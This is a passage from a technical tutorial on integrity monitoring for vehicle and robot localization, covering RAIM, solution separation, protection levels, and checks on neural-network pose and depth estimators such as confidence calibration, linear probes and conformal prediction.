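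With more measurements, the receiver can also find the faulty one. Suppose a car in the middle of its lane measures its sideways position from five roadside landmarks. Each measurement has an independent Gaussian error with a standard deviation of 0.10 m. The first four results are 0.04, −0.07, 0.08 and −0.05 m, but the fifth is 0.80 m because the software has mistaken that landmark for a similar one nearby. The average of all five puts the car 0.16 m off centre.

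Residual-based RAIM subtracts this average from each of the five measurements, squares the residuals, divides them by the variance of 0.01 m² and adds them up. The total is 52.7. When the measurements are good, the total follows a chi-squared distribution with four degrees of freedom (five measurements minus one unknown) and exceeds 28.5 only once in 100,000 checks. Since 52.7 is above 28.5, the test raises an alarm. Unlike an innovation test, it doesn't use the filter's prediction, so a filter that has drifted cannot make it reject good measurements.

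### Leaving measurements out

Solution separation recomputes the position several times, each time leaving out the measurements that one particular fault would affect. If that fault is present, the solution without those measurements is unaffected and diverges from the solution that uses all the measurements.

| Landmarks used | Position | Separation from the full solution |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 0.160 m | – |
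| Without landmark 1 | 0.190 m | 0.030 m |
| Without landmark 2 | 0.218 m | 0.058 m |
| Without landmark 3 | 0.180 m | 0.020 m |
| Without landmark 4 | 0.213 m | 0.053 m |
| Without landmark 5 | 0.000 m | −0.160 m |

The threshold depends on how far the solutions differ when nothing is wrong. The full solution has a standard deviation of 10 cm / √5 = 4.5 cm, and a solution from four landmarks has 10 cm / √4 = 5.0 cm. Because the two share four measurements, the variance of their difference is the difference of their variances:

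σ_sep = √(0.0025 − 0.0020) = 0.022 m

If the designers accept one false alarm in 100,000 checks and divide it equally among the five comparisons, each threshold is 4.75 of these standard deviations, or 0.106 m. Only the separation for landmark 5 exceeds it. The software excludes that landmark and repeats the test on the other four. The largest separation is now 0.027 m, below the new threshold of 0.136 m, and the estimated position is 0.00 m, which is correct.

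*Fault Detection and Exclusion Using Solution Separation and Chi Squared RAIM* contrasts solution separation, which compares positions, with the chi-squared test, which uses measurement residuals. In the landmark example, both tests lead to the same decision because every landmark has equal weight. With real satellites, one satellite may largely determine the height, so a fault in it can cause a large vertical error while adding little to the residuals. Solution separation shows that error directly, in metres.

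The WG-C Advanced RAIM Technical Subgroup (2019), a joint European and American group, keeps the chi-squared test in its reference algorithm as a sanity check. If the residuals are too large but no separation exceeds its threshold, the fault is probably of a kind the designers did not list. The receiver must then withdraw its protection level and may not try to repair the solution by exclusion.

### From thresholds to a protection level

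A fault just below the threshold raises no alarm, so the protection level has to cover it. Suppose landmark k is faulty. The subset solution, which excludes k, has an ordinary Gaussian error with standard deviation σ_k. If no alarm sounds, the full solution lies within the threshold T_k of the subset solution, so the full solution's error is at most T_k plus the subset solution's error, however large the fault is.

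*Advanced RAIM* adds up this risk over all the faults and finds the protection level PL at which the total equals the permitted risk P:

2 Q(PL / σ₀) + Σ p_k Q((PL − T_k) / σ_k) = P

Q(z) is the probability that a Gaussian error exceeds z standard deviations in one direction, σ₀ is the standard deviation of the full solution, and p_k is the prior probability of fault k. The first term covers the case without a fault. We assume a prior fault probability of one in 100,000 for each landmark and a permitted risk of one in ten million per check.

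| Situation | σ₀ | σ_k | Threshold | Share of the permitted risk | Protection level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five landmarks, alarm only | 4.5 cm | 5.0 cm | 10.6 cm | All | 0.25 m |
| Five landmarks, exclusion allowed | 4.5 cm | 5.0 cm | 10.6 cm | One sixth | 0.28 m |
| Four landmarks, after excluding one | 5.0 cm | 5.8 cm | 13.6 cm | One sixth | 0.33 m |

Exclusion adds ways to be wrong, because the software may remove a good landmark and keep a bad one. The WG-C Advanced RAIM Technical Subgroup describes a scheme that divides the permitted risk equally among the possible outcomes. Here there are six: no exclusion, or the exclusion of any one of the five landmarks. Dividing the risk raises the protection level even when every landmark is good.

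After the exclusion, the protection level of 0.33 m is still below the car's alert limit of 0.55 m, so the car can continue. If the landmark measurements were twice as noisy, every distance in the table would double. The protection level after exclusion would be 0.66 m, which is above the alert limit, so the car could not use its position even though it had excluded the faulty landmark.

The most accurate estimate does not always have the smallest protection level. Suppose the car has one precise landmark with a standard deviation of 5 cm and two rough ones with 20 cm. The most accurate combination relies almost entirely on the precise landmark and has a standard deviation of 4.7 cm. But the two rough landmarks can hardly reveal an error in the precise one, so the protection level is 0.95 m. A plain average of the three has a standard deviation of 9.6 cm but a protection level of 0.58 m.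 The subgroup's algorithm includes a similar adjustment, which gives up some accuracy when the protection level would otherwise exceed the alert limit.

### The prior probabilities

The bound needs a prior probability for every fault it covers, which is the probability that the fault is present before anyone looks at the measurements. Aviation assigns one to each satellite for failing by itself, for example through a clock fault, and one to each constellation, such as GPS or Galileo, for a fault that affects several of its satellites together. *Advanced RAIM* reports two such constellation faults in the Russian system GLONASS. In the worst case, the faulty signals are all consistent with the same wrong position, so only a solution that leaves out the whole constellation can reveal the error.

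Faults that the software does not test for also count against the permitted risk. In the landmark example, the probability that two landmarks fail together is about one in a billion, which uses up 1% of the permitted risk. If the prior for each landmark were ten times higher, at one in 10,000, pairs of faults would use up nearly all of it, and the software could not compute a protection level without also computing solutions with two landmarks left out. A prior ten times lower would only reduce the final protection level from 0.33 to 0.29 m. An overcautious prior can therefore have a small or large effect, depending on whether it forces the software to test for another combination of faults.

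For satellites, the priors come from years of service records and the operators' performance commitments. A robotics team usually has neither for its landmarks or scan matches. To show with 95% confidence that a mismatch occurs less than once in 100,000 checks, the team would need about 300,000 independent checks with no mismatches. The checks in one drive are not independent, since a confusing building stays in view for many seconds.

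### Protection levels for a satellite and inertial smoother

The method described so far computes each position from one moment's measurements. A smoother also uses earlier measurements and inertial data, so a team might expect to rerun the whole optimization for every fault. Hu and colleagues avoided this on their two Hong Kong drives. The newest satellite ranges affect only the newest state directly, so the software can subtract their contribution from the final covariance:

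Λ₋ = Λ − Hᵀ R⁻¹ H

Here Λ is the inverse of the covariance of the newest state, R is the variance of the removed ranges, and H relates those ranges to the state. In the landmark example, the full solution has a variance of 0.002 m², so Λ is 500. Each landmark contributes 1/0.01 = 100. Removing one leaves 400, which corresponds to a variance of 0.0025 m², the same as averaging four landmarks directly. On the longer drive, the software evaluated about 170 combinations of faults at each time step in 0.63 milliseconds on a desktop computer.

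The prior fault probabilities were one in 100,000 for each satellite and one in 10,000 for each constellation, with a permitted risk of one in ten million. When Hu and colleagues tested only for satellite faults, the untested constellation faults alone carried about 3,000 times the permitted risk, so no protection level was possible. Testing for each satellite fault and each constellation fault individually made a protection level possible, but the untested combinations of faults still used up 88% of the permitted risk. Testing for pairs of faults as well reduced that share to about 0.01%.

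They also added artificial faults to the recorded ranges of the longer drive:

- **Sudden errors of 60 m in one satellite and 80 m in two.** Earlier screening steps removed the faulty ranges, and the protection levels stayed valid.
- **Errors between −80 and +80 m across the GPS satellites.** The separation test responded after six seconds and withdrew the protection level at 12 time steps.
- **Errors of +30 and −30 m in two satellites for one time step.** The separation reached 97% of its threshold and raised no alarm. The horizontal error was 9.6 m and the protection level 14.1 m, so the bound covered the undetected fault.
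- **An error in one satellite growing by 2 m per second, up to a cap of 80 m.** The separation peaked at 73% of its threshold. A check on the residuals withdrew the protection level once.

The true error never exceeded a valid protection level in these tests, but the slow fault exposed a weakness in the method. When the software removes a faulty satellite's newest range, that satellite's earlier ranges have already shifted the smoother's 15-second history. The "clean" solution still contains part of the fault, so the separation is too small. Hu and colleagues say a complete treatment would remove all of that satellite's ranges in the window. Their bound also leaves out inertial sensor faults and the risk that the screening removes the wrong satellite.

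In the urban canyon, the bound kept the system from using bad positions but left it with few usable ones. The largest horizontal error with a valid protection level was 56 m, and the protection level at that moment was at least 67 m, above the 15 m alert limit. The protection level was valid but too large for 62% of the drive, which accounts for most of the lost availability.

### Earlier transfers to cameras and particle filters

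*Visual Measurement Integrity Monitoring for UAV Localization* (Li and Waslander, 2019) monitors the visual features in a drone's stereo images the way satellite navigation monitors satellites. Satellites rarely fail together, but more than 10% of the visual features in one image can be mismatched. The software therefore repeatedly removes the worst feature until the remaining residuals pass a chi-squared test. It then assumes that at most one mismatch is left and computes the largest error it could cause without failing the test. Adding three standard deviations for noise gives the protection level. The method doesn't require prior probabilities, but the paper gives no integrity risk for the bound.

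On five recorded flights in a machine hall, with the default noise setting, the usual bound of three standard deviations contained the error along one axis in only 22% to 54% of images. The protection level contained it in about 95% of images on four flights and 85% on the fifth. With a larger noise setting, the protection level contained it in nearly 100% on the four flights and about 95% on the fifth. Li and Waslander suspected errors in the map on the fifth flight. The typical error was 3.2 cm when measured against the true position, but 1.1 cm when they built the map with the drone's own SLAM software and measured positions against that software's trajectory. When features all share the same map error, they can be consistent with one another, and the residual test then can't detect the error.

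Allowing for many simultaneous faults also increases the number of solutions to compute. With ten satellites, allowing for one fault takes ten subset solutions, but allowing for up to six takes 847. Gupta and Gao (2021), in *Reliable GNSS Localization Against Multiple Faults Using a Particle Filter Framework*, instead tracked many candidate positions and gave less weight to satellites that disagreed with the likely positions, so computing time grows only in proportion to the number of satellites.

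In simulations with faults of about 100 m, this method had a typical error of 12.4 m with up to six faults among ten satellites, compared with 22.9 m for a competing method that considered at most two faults. With at most one fault among five satellites, the competing method was more accurate, at 4.8 m against 11.0 m. Gupta and Gao also report frequent false alarms. A vehicle that spends most of its time under open sky would lose accuracy and availability in exchange for the protection.

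*A Particle Filtering Framework for Integrity Risk of GNSS-Camera Sensor Fusion* (Mohanty, Gupta and Gao, 2021) supplements satellite ranges with camera images matched to a database of street photographs. On a 2.3 km drive in Frankfurt with nine of twelve ranges faulty, the typical error fell from 26.6 to 10.6 m. The software gives an image less weight the more it disagrees with the satellite ranges. This protects the estimate from bad images, but it also suppresses a correct image if the satellite ranges agree on a wrong position. The calculation treats the two sources as independent, although both use the same motion data and candidate positions.

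### Running two or three complete estimators

A vehicle can also compare whole estimators, such as lidar, visual and radar odometry. Their position estimates drift apart even when all are working correctly, so it is better to compare their estimates of how far the vehicle has moved in the last few seconds. Suppose a car drives 5 m through a smooth tunnel, and lidar odometry estimates 2.1 m, visual odometry 5.0 m and radar odometry 5.1 m. In recordings of normal driving, any two of them almost never differed by more than 0.4 m over this distance.

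With only the lidar and the camera, the difference of 2.9 m shows that at least one is wrong, but not which. Adding the radar identifies the lidar as the faulty one, provided that no more than one of the three has failed. The limit of 0.4 m should come from recordings rather than the reported covariances, because the lidar filters in the offline test were so overconfident that limits computed from their covariances would raise alarms almost constantly.

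| What fails | Two estimators | Three estimators |
|---|---|---|
| One estimator alone | Alarm, culprit unknown | Alarm, culprit identified |
| Two, with different errors | Alarm | Alarm, but all three disagree |
| Two, with the same error | No alarm | Alarm, but the correct estimator is outvoted |
| All, with the same error | No alarm | No alarm |

A second estimator increases the number of interruptions. The delivery robot's estimator fails 40 times in 1,000 hours. If a second one fails just as often but at different times, a perfect comparison raises 80 alarms, 40 of them when the main estimator was good. Joerger, Stevanovic and colleagues likewise note in *Integrity risk and continuity risk for fault detection and exclusion* that more satellite signals improve monitoring but also make it more likely that some satellite is faulty. A third estimator raises the number of failures to 120,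 but the robot can continue with the two that agree, so most of these failures need not stop it.

Each additional estimator takes processor time and may need its own sensor. It also has to be calibrated against the others, so two estimators require one pairwise calibration and three require three. But an estimator used only as a check can be crude. Wheel odometry with a 2% error is too inaccurate to navigate by for long, but over 5 m it is off by only about 10 cm, which is accurate enough to show that the lidar's estimate is 2.9 m short.

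### When agreement means little

On the longer Hong Kong drive, two solutions agreed because they had nearly the same error. The smoother had a steady offset of 7.2 m to the north, and the position from the satellites alone was 7.0 m too far north, so their averages differed by 0.2 m. The software compares the two positions at each time step, but only as an auxiliary warning, because both use the same satellite ranges.

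A rough example shows how much a shared fault weakens the evidence from agreement. Suppose a lidar estimate is bad 1% of the time. A visual estimate agrees with it 99% of the time when the lidar estimate is good, 1% of the time when only the lidar has failed, and always when both have the same fault.

| Probability that the lidar estimate is bad | No shared faults | A tenth of the lidar's failures are shared |
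|---|---|---|
| Before the comparison | 1% | 1% |
| After the two agree | 0.01% | 0.11% |
| After the two disagree | 50% | 47% |

Shared faults make a bad estimate eleven times as likely after an agreement, but they hardly change the meaning of a disagreement. In this example, both estimates are wrong in the same way about once in 1,000 checks, and adding more estimators with the same fault would not change that rate.

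Estimators that use different sensors can still share components:

- **Map.** If the map places a street half a metre too far east, a lidar and a camera that both locate themselves on it will make the same error.
- **Clock.** If the computer receives all sensor data 50 milliseconds late and stamps them on arrival, a car at 20 m/s appears 1 m behind its true position in every estimate.
- **Calibration.** If engineers calibrated the camera against the lidar, an error in the lidar's mounting angle carries over to the camera.
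- **Inertial sensor.** In a dark, smooth tunnel, a lidar-inertial and a visual-inertial estimator may both fall back on the same accelerometer. A bias in its readings would carry both estimates off in the same direction.

A team can look for shared faults in recordings that have a reference trajectory. If two estimators each fail in 100 of 10,000 stretches of driving, independent failures should coincide about once. Twelve coincidences would be strong evidence of a common cause, such as a shared component or a place that is difficult for both. The team can also replay the recordings with the map shifted by half a metre or the time stamps delayed, to see whether the comparison raises an alarm. If it doesn't, the estimators are not independent with respect to that fault.

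The protection level can account for a shared component in the same way as a satellite constellation. The software assigns the component its own prior probability of a fault and computes a solution that does not use it. If every estimator on the vehicle needs the map, no such solution exists, and the whole probability of a dangerous map error counts against the permitted risk. If the permitted risk is one in ten million and the probability of a dangerous map error is one in 100,000, no protection level can meet the requirement, however closely the estimators agree. A direct measurement of the distance to the lane markings would give the car a sideways position that does not depend on the map, which the software could use to check the map.

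## Monitoring estimators that use neural networks

Many camera-based estimators use neural networks to predict the distance to each pixel, match points between images or compute the camera's pose. The networks MASt3R and VGGT, for example, take two or more images of a scene and output a 3D position for every pixel. They also output a confidence for each pixel, rather than the innovations or scan matches that a monitor can check in a conventional filter, and this confidence can be high when the position is wrong.

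### What a network's confidence measures

The network learns its confidence C as a weight on its own error e. Deng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Calibration Audit of Confidence in Feed-Forward 3D Reconstruction Models*, give the quantity that training minimises, summed over all pixels:

C e − α ln C

The first term penalizes an error more where the confidence is high, and the second rewards high confidence. For a given error e, the loss is lowest at C = α/e, where α is a constant, so software can recover the expected error from a confidence by computing α/C. If α is 0.2 and a group of similar training pixels has an average error of 0.05, in units of the scene's size, the network learns a confidence of 4 for those pixels.

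That figure is an average over the training data. If pixels with a confidence of 4 have an average error of 0.2 in a dark warehouse, the expected error is a quarter of the actual average, and the output does not show the discrepancy.

Deng and colleagues tested seven networks on 13 datasets. In nearly every combination, pixels with lower confidence tended to have larger errors, so confidence was useful for ranking pixels within an image. But the typical error was 2.4 times what the confidence implied, and the mismatch was usually worst where confidence was highest. MASt3R's errors were about twice the implied size at low confidence and 15 times at the highest.

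Longer training did not solve the overconfidence. Deng and colleagues trained a new confidence output for DUSt3R, an older network of the same family, until it was accurate on the training frames, but it was still overconfident on other frames.

Confidence in individual points is also an indirect measure of whether the camera's pose is right. *GeoCond* (2026) tested how well VGGT's confidence separates good poses from those wrong by more than 30 degrees. It used the AUROC, the probability that a random failure gets a worse score than a random success, so guessing gives 50%. VGGT's confidence scored 83% indoors and 66% on scenes unlike the training data. The score of a small added network trained to judge reliability dropped less, from 85% to 80%.

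On the unfamiliar scenes, rescaling VGGT's confidence produced failure probabilities that were right to within about one percentage point on average. This is not enough to make it a good monitor, because a monitor can be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing good poses from bad ones. For example, if a fifth of all poses are wrong, a monitor that assigns every pose a 20% risk is perfectly calibrated.

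### Learned SLAM in near-darkness

In *Confidently Lost*, Rajule, Neelamagam and Bera (2026) ran MASt3R-SLAM, which builds a map from video using the MASt3R network, on six recordings of dark scenes. On one recording, the system processed 1,605 frames but stored only 7 as keyframes, which it uses to build its map. Every health signal was normal. The system ran at 14.6 frames per second, skipped no frames, rejected no links between keyframes and never tried to recover its position. It also saved a trajectory file that the standard accuracy test could score.

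The failure began with the test for matching pixels. For each pair of images, the network predicts the scene's 3D shape from both views. The software accepts a match if the pixel's two predicted positions are within 10 cm of each other. In near-darkness, about 93% of pixels passed.

To find out where this agreement came from, Rajule and colleagues gave the network two unrelated frames of random noise with nine brightness levels, similar to the dark images. In the noise frames, 93.6% of pixels passed the check, compared with 93.5% in a real pair of dark frames. Both predictions come from the same network, which produced nearly the same shape for both views when there was no visible structure. The agreement therefore came from a shared fault, as when two estimators use the same wrong map. A separate confidence threshold rejected all the matches between the noise frames but accepted most of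 those between the real dark frames.

MASt3R-SLAM bases two decisions on the share of pixels that pass both tests. That share was around 0.4 in good light and rose to about 0.7 in the dark.

- **Adding a keyframe.** The system adds one when the share falls below 0.333, which normally means that the camera has moved on to something new. In the dark it stayed high, so the system kept almost nothing.
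- **Recovering a lost position.** The system accepts a candidate location when the share is above 0.30. On another dark recording, it accepted 497 of 543 attempts and linked the map to wrong places.

The recordings include the true camera poses, so Rajule and colleagues could check the matches with an epipolar test. For each point in one image, the two poses determine a line in the other image on which the correct match must lie. Rajule and colleagues counted a match as wrong if it was more than 5 pixels from its line. In 85 pairs of dark frames, 97% to 100% of the accepted matches were wrong, compared with at most 1.5% in bright recordings. Randomly shuffled matches were wrong 97% to 98% of the time, so the accepted matches in the dark frames were no better than chance.

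### A high match rate as the alarm

A match rate near 100% between two keyframes is suspicious, even though a low rate is the usual warning sign, because the camera has usually moved far enough that many pixels have no good counterpart. With MASt3R-SLAM's original weights, the match rate (the share of pixels within 10 cm) was 0.37 to 0.61 in working runs and 0.82 to 0.93 in failed ones. The software already computes this rate, so monitoring it requires no extra computation.

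With an alarm threshold of 0.65, the detector caught 9 of 11 failed runs and raised no alarm in 55 working ones. Rajule and colleagues chose the threshold on the same runs, so this result is in-sample. Even if the 55 runs were independent, a detector with a false alarm rate of about 5% could still have raised no false alarms in them.

The threshold did not work for a walking robot with a different camera. On one walk in dim light, the system tracked its route normally, but the share was 0.72, which would have triggered a false alarm. The share's normal level depends on the camera, the image encoding and the 10 cm acceptance distance. Dividing the share by the same camera's value in good light didn't give a safe threshold either, because working runs reached 1.63 times that value and failures started at 1.65 times. On the two darkest of four routes, the share was still higher in failed runs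 with the original weights than in working runs with the same camera, but on the other two routes it did not distinguish failed runs from working ones.

The alarm can also come late, because the system computes this share only when it links keyframes, and a failing system creates few of them. In the silent failures, the first value arrived after 5.6 to 10.5 seconds, enough time for a robot moving at 1 m/s to travel 6 to 10 m. Checking neighbouring frames doesn't help, because they agree in both failed and working runs. A team should also raise an alarm if the robot moves for several seconds and the system produces no value.

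Several changes to the system increased the number of keyframes without producing a correct map. The table shows results for the 1,605-frame recording, made in a room of about 3 by 4 m.

| Change | Keyframes | Share of pixels that agree | Position error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 0.93 | Too few keyframes to measure |
| Accept matches only within 2 cm | 71 | 0.46 | 1.24 m |
| Use network weights adapted to low light | 201 | 0.37 | 1.32 m |
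| Switch to the adapted weights at the first alarm | 187 | 0.40 after the switch | 1.27 m |

With the adapted weights, the share looked normal even though 97% of the accepted matches were still wrong. The adaptation had lowered the network's confidence without correcting its geometry. Brightening the images beforehand made the results worse, with at most 13 keyframes on any recording.

The detector also missed other kinds of failure. When the software used a less precise number format, the system rejected 94% of its keyframe links, but the share was 0.48, a normal value. On raw camera data, the system visibly lost tracking and made hundreds of recovery attempts, but the share again did not separate failed runs from working ones. Rajule and colleagues recommend also checking the number of recovery attempts and comparing the map with the robot's odometry.

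### Predicted variance and ensembles

A network can learn to output a variance σ² along with each depth by minimising the Gaussian log score, which Rønning and colleagues also used to test lidar filters. The score is lowest when σ² equals the average squared error of similar training pixels. Landgraf, Qin and Ulrich (2025), in *A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models*, added five uncertainty methods to the depth network Depth Anything V2 and tested them on four datasets. They found predicted variance particularly promising because it gave reliable uncertainties with about the same accuracy and computing time as the original network. But the variance is learned from training data, so it can be too small in an unfamiliar scene.

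An ensemble uses several separately trained networks, which tend to agree on familiar images and differ on unfamiliar ones. The total variance is the average of their predicted variances plus the variance between their predictions. For example, if five networks each report a standard deviation of 0.2 m for the distance to a wall, the total variance is 0.04 m² plus the variance between their five distance estimates.

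| Scene | Five predictions | Mean | Total standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 4.8, 5.1, 5.0, 5.3, 4.8 m | 5.0 m | 0.28 m |
| Unfamiliar | 3.1, 5.9, 4.2, 7.0, 4.8 m | 5.0 m | 1.36 m |

An ensemble of five networks requires five training runs, five sets of weights in memory and five network runs per image. A less demanding method runs one network several times with random parts switched off, and another repeats only some of the network's layers. Disagreement among the outputs can still understate the error. Deng and colleagues tested Marigold, a network that samples a different depth map on each run, and found that 90% intervals computed from ten samples contained the true depth for only 17% to 41% of pixels.

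Sudhakar, Karaman and Sze (2026), in *UfM*, compare predictions from successive views instead, so the robot needs only one network run per image. Their software works as follows:

1. It summarises the predicted depths as a small set of 3D blobs.
2. It projects the blobs from earlier views into the current image and pairs those that overlap with current ones.
3. It measures the distance between the paired blobs in 3D, and adds this disagreement to the predicted variance.

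On 100 recordings of indoor scenes unlike the training data, the method had 24% to 28% lower calibration error than an ensemble and used 3% as much energy. It assumes a static scene and known camera poses, so a wrong pose can create disagreement even when the depths are right. It also cannot detect a depth error that is the same from every view.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Out-of-distribution detection tests whether an image resembles the training data. The nearest-neighbour method has three steps:

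1. Run the network on the training images and store its internal features, the numbers that its middle layers compute.
2. For each new image, measure the distance from its features to the fifth-closest stored set.
3. Raise an alarm if the distance exceeds a limit chosen on other normal images.

Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, tested this method and two others, Gram and ViM, on a network that detects people in photographs. Gram checks whether correlations between features stay within their range in training. ViM measures how much of a new feature vector lies outside the main directions of the training features. Zimmermann and colleagues tested all three against a monitor that was trained on the detector's actual failures and compares the detector's features with those of DINO, a general-purpose image network. They set each threshold for a 5%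 false alarm rate on normal photographs and used the same threshold on drawings, paintings, bad weather and other unusual images.

| Monitor | People found in accepted normal photographs | People found in accepted unusual images | AUROC, normal | AUROC, unusual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3% | 29.1% | – | – |
| Nearest neighbour | 65.1% | 32.8% | 54% | 69% |
| Gram | 65.4% | 29.8% | 53% | 52% |
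| ViM | 65.5% | 32.4% | 53% | 66% |
| Trained on failures | 84.5% | 34.2% | 93% | 80% |

On normal photographs, the three out-of-distribution methods did little better than guessing. For example, the detector missed people who were small or partly hidden, even though such images are common in the training data. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* that whether an input is familiar does not determine whether it is safe. A drone that flies over a red roof for the first time may still estimate its position well.

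The methods did better on unusual images, where unfamiliarity and failure often occur together. Nearest neighbour and ViM both beat the trained monitor on sketches, and nearest neighbour also beat it on images of handmade objects. But no monitor made the detector safe on these images, since the detector still missed about two thirds of the people in the ones that the best monitor accepted.

The check can also protect software that uses a sequence of estimates. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026) describes a system that tracks a person near a robot. If the camera image differs too much from the training data, the system discards the estimated body pose, substitutes one from its latest motion prediction and marks it as invalid. A rule stops the motion predictor from running indefinitely on its own predictions.

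### Training a second network to predict errors

A team can also train a monitor directly on the estimator's successes and failures. The team runs the estimator on recordings with a reference, labels each output as good or failed, and trains a classifier to predict the label from information available at runtime. Rahman, Corke and Dayoub (2021), in *Run-time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception*, trace the idea to work from before deep learning, including a classifier that predicted when software for estimating human poses would fail.

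Srinivasan and Nordström (2026), in *Does VGGT Know What It Does Not Know?*, monitored VGGT's camera poses with a linear probe, a weighted sum of the network's internal features that gives a failure probability. They used 903 difficult image pairs, such as an aerial and a ground view of the same gate, and counted a pose as failed if the median epipolar error exceeded 50 pixels. VGGT failed on 35% of the pairs. They tested the probe on image categories absent from its training data.

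| | VGGT's own confidence | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, all pairs | 79.7% | 93.5% |
| AUROC, the half with the highest confidence | 69.9% | 90.0% |
| Failures caught, with a similar number of alarms | 68% | 88% |
| Alarms that were correct | 61% | 79% |
| Failure rate in the half that each ranks safest | 12.4% | 3.8% |

A classifier trained on all of VGGT's outputs reached only 77.7%, so the internal features contain information about failures that the outputs lack. The useful signal appears midway through the layers that combine the two images. Features from layers that process each image separately never gave more than about 65%.

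Without retraining, the probe also worked on photographs of landmarks, with an AUROC of 97.5% for rotation errors above 15 degrees, although there were only 22 such failures. It did not transfer to indoor pairs taken a few centimetres apart, where VGGT often gets the direction of movement wrong. The probe's AUROC there was 44% for pose errors above 15 degrees, slightly worse than guessing. A new probe trained on indoor scenes reached 91%. The features therefore contained the information needed to detect these failures, but the original training examples had not included them. Consecutive frames from a slow robot are also close together, so a team should train the probe on pairs with the spacing its robot uses.

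### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns an estimator's past errors into a region that contains the true value with a stated probability. It works with any estimator and doesn't assume Gaussian errors. The team needs a calibration set, which is a set of estimates with known errors that it did not use for training. Balakrishnan, Bernard and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Assurance for Autonomous Systems with Multiple Sensor Modalities*, give the rule. For k errors and a permitted miss probability δ, sort the errors and take the one at rank

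p = ⌈(k + 1)(1 − δ)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. Suppose a team has 19 position errors, in centimetres:

2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 5, 6, 7, 8, 8, 9, 10, 11, 12, 14, 16, 19, 24, 41

For a 90% region, p is 20 × 0.9 = 18. The 18th smallest error is 24 cm, so the region extends 24 cm from the estimate in every direction. The rule works because a new error from the same conditions is equally likely to take any of the 20 ranks among the old ones, and 18 of those ranks put it within the region. The errors must be exchangeable, meaning every order of the 20 is equally likely.

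A 99% region would need the 20th of 19 errors, which doesn't exist, so the team would need at least 99 errors. To meet the one-in-ten-million risk permitted in the Hong Kong satellite tests, the team would need 9,999,999 errors.

Successive video frames are not exchangeable, because their errors are correlated in time. If all 19 errors came from two seconds in one bright corridor, they might all lie between 3 and 5 cm and give a 90% region of 5 cm, which could be far too small in the next building. Misses also cluster, so a 10% miss rate can mean that the region misses the true value for six consecutive minutes in every hour. One solution is to treat a whole drive as a single sample and use its largest error. Balakrishnan and colleagues similarly used one score for each of 1,000 simulated 60-second runs when they verified a check that compares camera and radio positions. The resulting guarantee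 covers a new run in the same simulator.

**Changed conditions.** If fog doubles every error in the example, only 14 of the 19 stay within 24 cm, and the 90% region's coverage drops to about 74%. Sudhakar and colleagues rejected conformal prediction for their robot because they had no calibration data from the places where the robot would operate.

**Differences between frames.** The guarantee holds only on average across frames, so the region can be too small in difficult moments and too large in easy ones. Pathak and Seifi (2026), in *Adaptive Geodesic Conformal Prediction for Egocentric Camera Pose Estimation*, tested 90% regions on video from head-mounted cameras in kitchens. The regions contained the true pose in about 90% of all frames, but in only about 60% of the quarter with the largest errors. This gap is almost entirely due to selecting that quarter by error size. If the region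 misses the true pose in 10 frames out of 100, those are the 10 with the largest errors, so they make up 40% of the worst 25 and leave 60% covered.

For the worst quarter, the figure varied between people from 24% to 86%, which implies that overall coverage of the 90% region ranged from about 81% to 96%. Pathak and Seifi calibrated on the first half of each person's recordings and tested on the second, so coverage did not reliably reach 90% even for the same person in the same kind of room.

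They then scaled the region by the predicted difficulty of each frame. The software divides each calibration error by its frame's difficulty, finds the quantile as before, and multiplies it by the new frame's difficulty. For a simple constant-velocity predictor, this raised the figure for the worst quarter from about 75% to 93% at the shortest prediction time. The overall figure stayed around 93%, so most of the remaining misses were in frames with smaller errors, where they are less likely to matter.

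Such corrections depend on recognising difficult scenes. Deng and colleagues tested four published refinements, which give more weight to calibration frames that resemble the new one. None increased the share of new scenes with roughly the right coverage, because scenes with similar confidence values had errors of different sizes. *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* (Marques and Berenson, 2026) uses camera images to adjust the region and gives a guarantee for unseen environments. The method covers errors in predicting a robot's next state, so a team would have to adapt and test it for pose estimates.

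### What each design needs

The designs differ most in the data and the access to the network that they require.

| Design | Data with known errors | Examples of failures | Extra computing on the vehicle | Access to the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted variance | For training | Not specifically | Almost none | Retraining |
| Ensemble of five | For training | Not specifically | Four more network runs per image | Retraining |
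| Disagreement between views | None | None | Small | Outputs and camera poses |
| Out-of-distribution detection | None, unless the team keeps only good outputs | None | Feature comparison | Usually internal features |
| Learned error predictor | For training | Many, of each important type | One linear layer, or a second large network | Usually internal features |
| Conformal prediction | For calibration, from the conditions of use | Enough large errors to set the region | Almost none | Outputs only |

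Ferreira and colleagues conclude from their survey that a general ranking is not yet possible because results conflict and test methods differ. A team that buys a closed network can still compare its outputs between views, check them against odometry and compute conformal regions. If the team can read the internal features and has labelled failures, a linear probe is a good first choice because it takes so little computation. The team has to retest the probe whenever the network changes, since retraining can change the features.

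Failure examples are usually the hardest requirement to meet. Srinivasan and Nordström had about 315 failures because they chose difficult images. If a robot's network fails once in 1,000 independent frames, collecting that many would take about 315,000 labelled frames. *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning Components* (Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues, 2024) creates failure examples by degrading the data, and tests this on images of speed signs. But degraded data may not reproduce real failures. When Rajule and colleagues darkened bright recordings, the clear gap between working and failed runs disappeared. A team that trains on degraded images should therefore keep some real failures for testing.

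## Finding the fault and choosing what the vehicle does

A vehicle's monitors can give conflicting results. Suppose a car's lidar and camera each estimate its position, and fusion software combines the two into a third estimate. One check shows that the lidar and camera disagree, while another shows that the camera and the fused estimate agree. If only the lidar is wrong, the car can ignore it and drive on. But if the fused estimate contains an error from the camera, the car is steering by a wrong position.

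### Diagnostic graphs

*Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2023) organises such checks in a diagnostic graph. The graph lists the ways each module and its output can fail, and connects every test to the failures that could trigger it. It also connects each module to its output, so a wrong output is evidence that the module failed. The software then searches for the smallest set of failures that explains all the failed tests.

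The table works this out for the car's three modules. It adapts an example from the paper that uses obstacle detectors.

| Lidar–camera test | Camera–fusion test | Smallest explanation | A less likely alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | No fault | All three share the same error |
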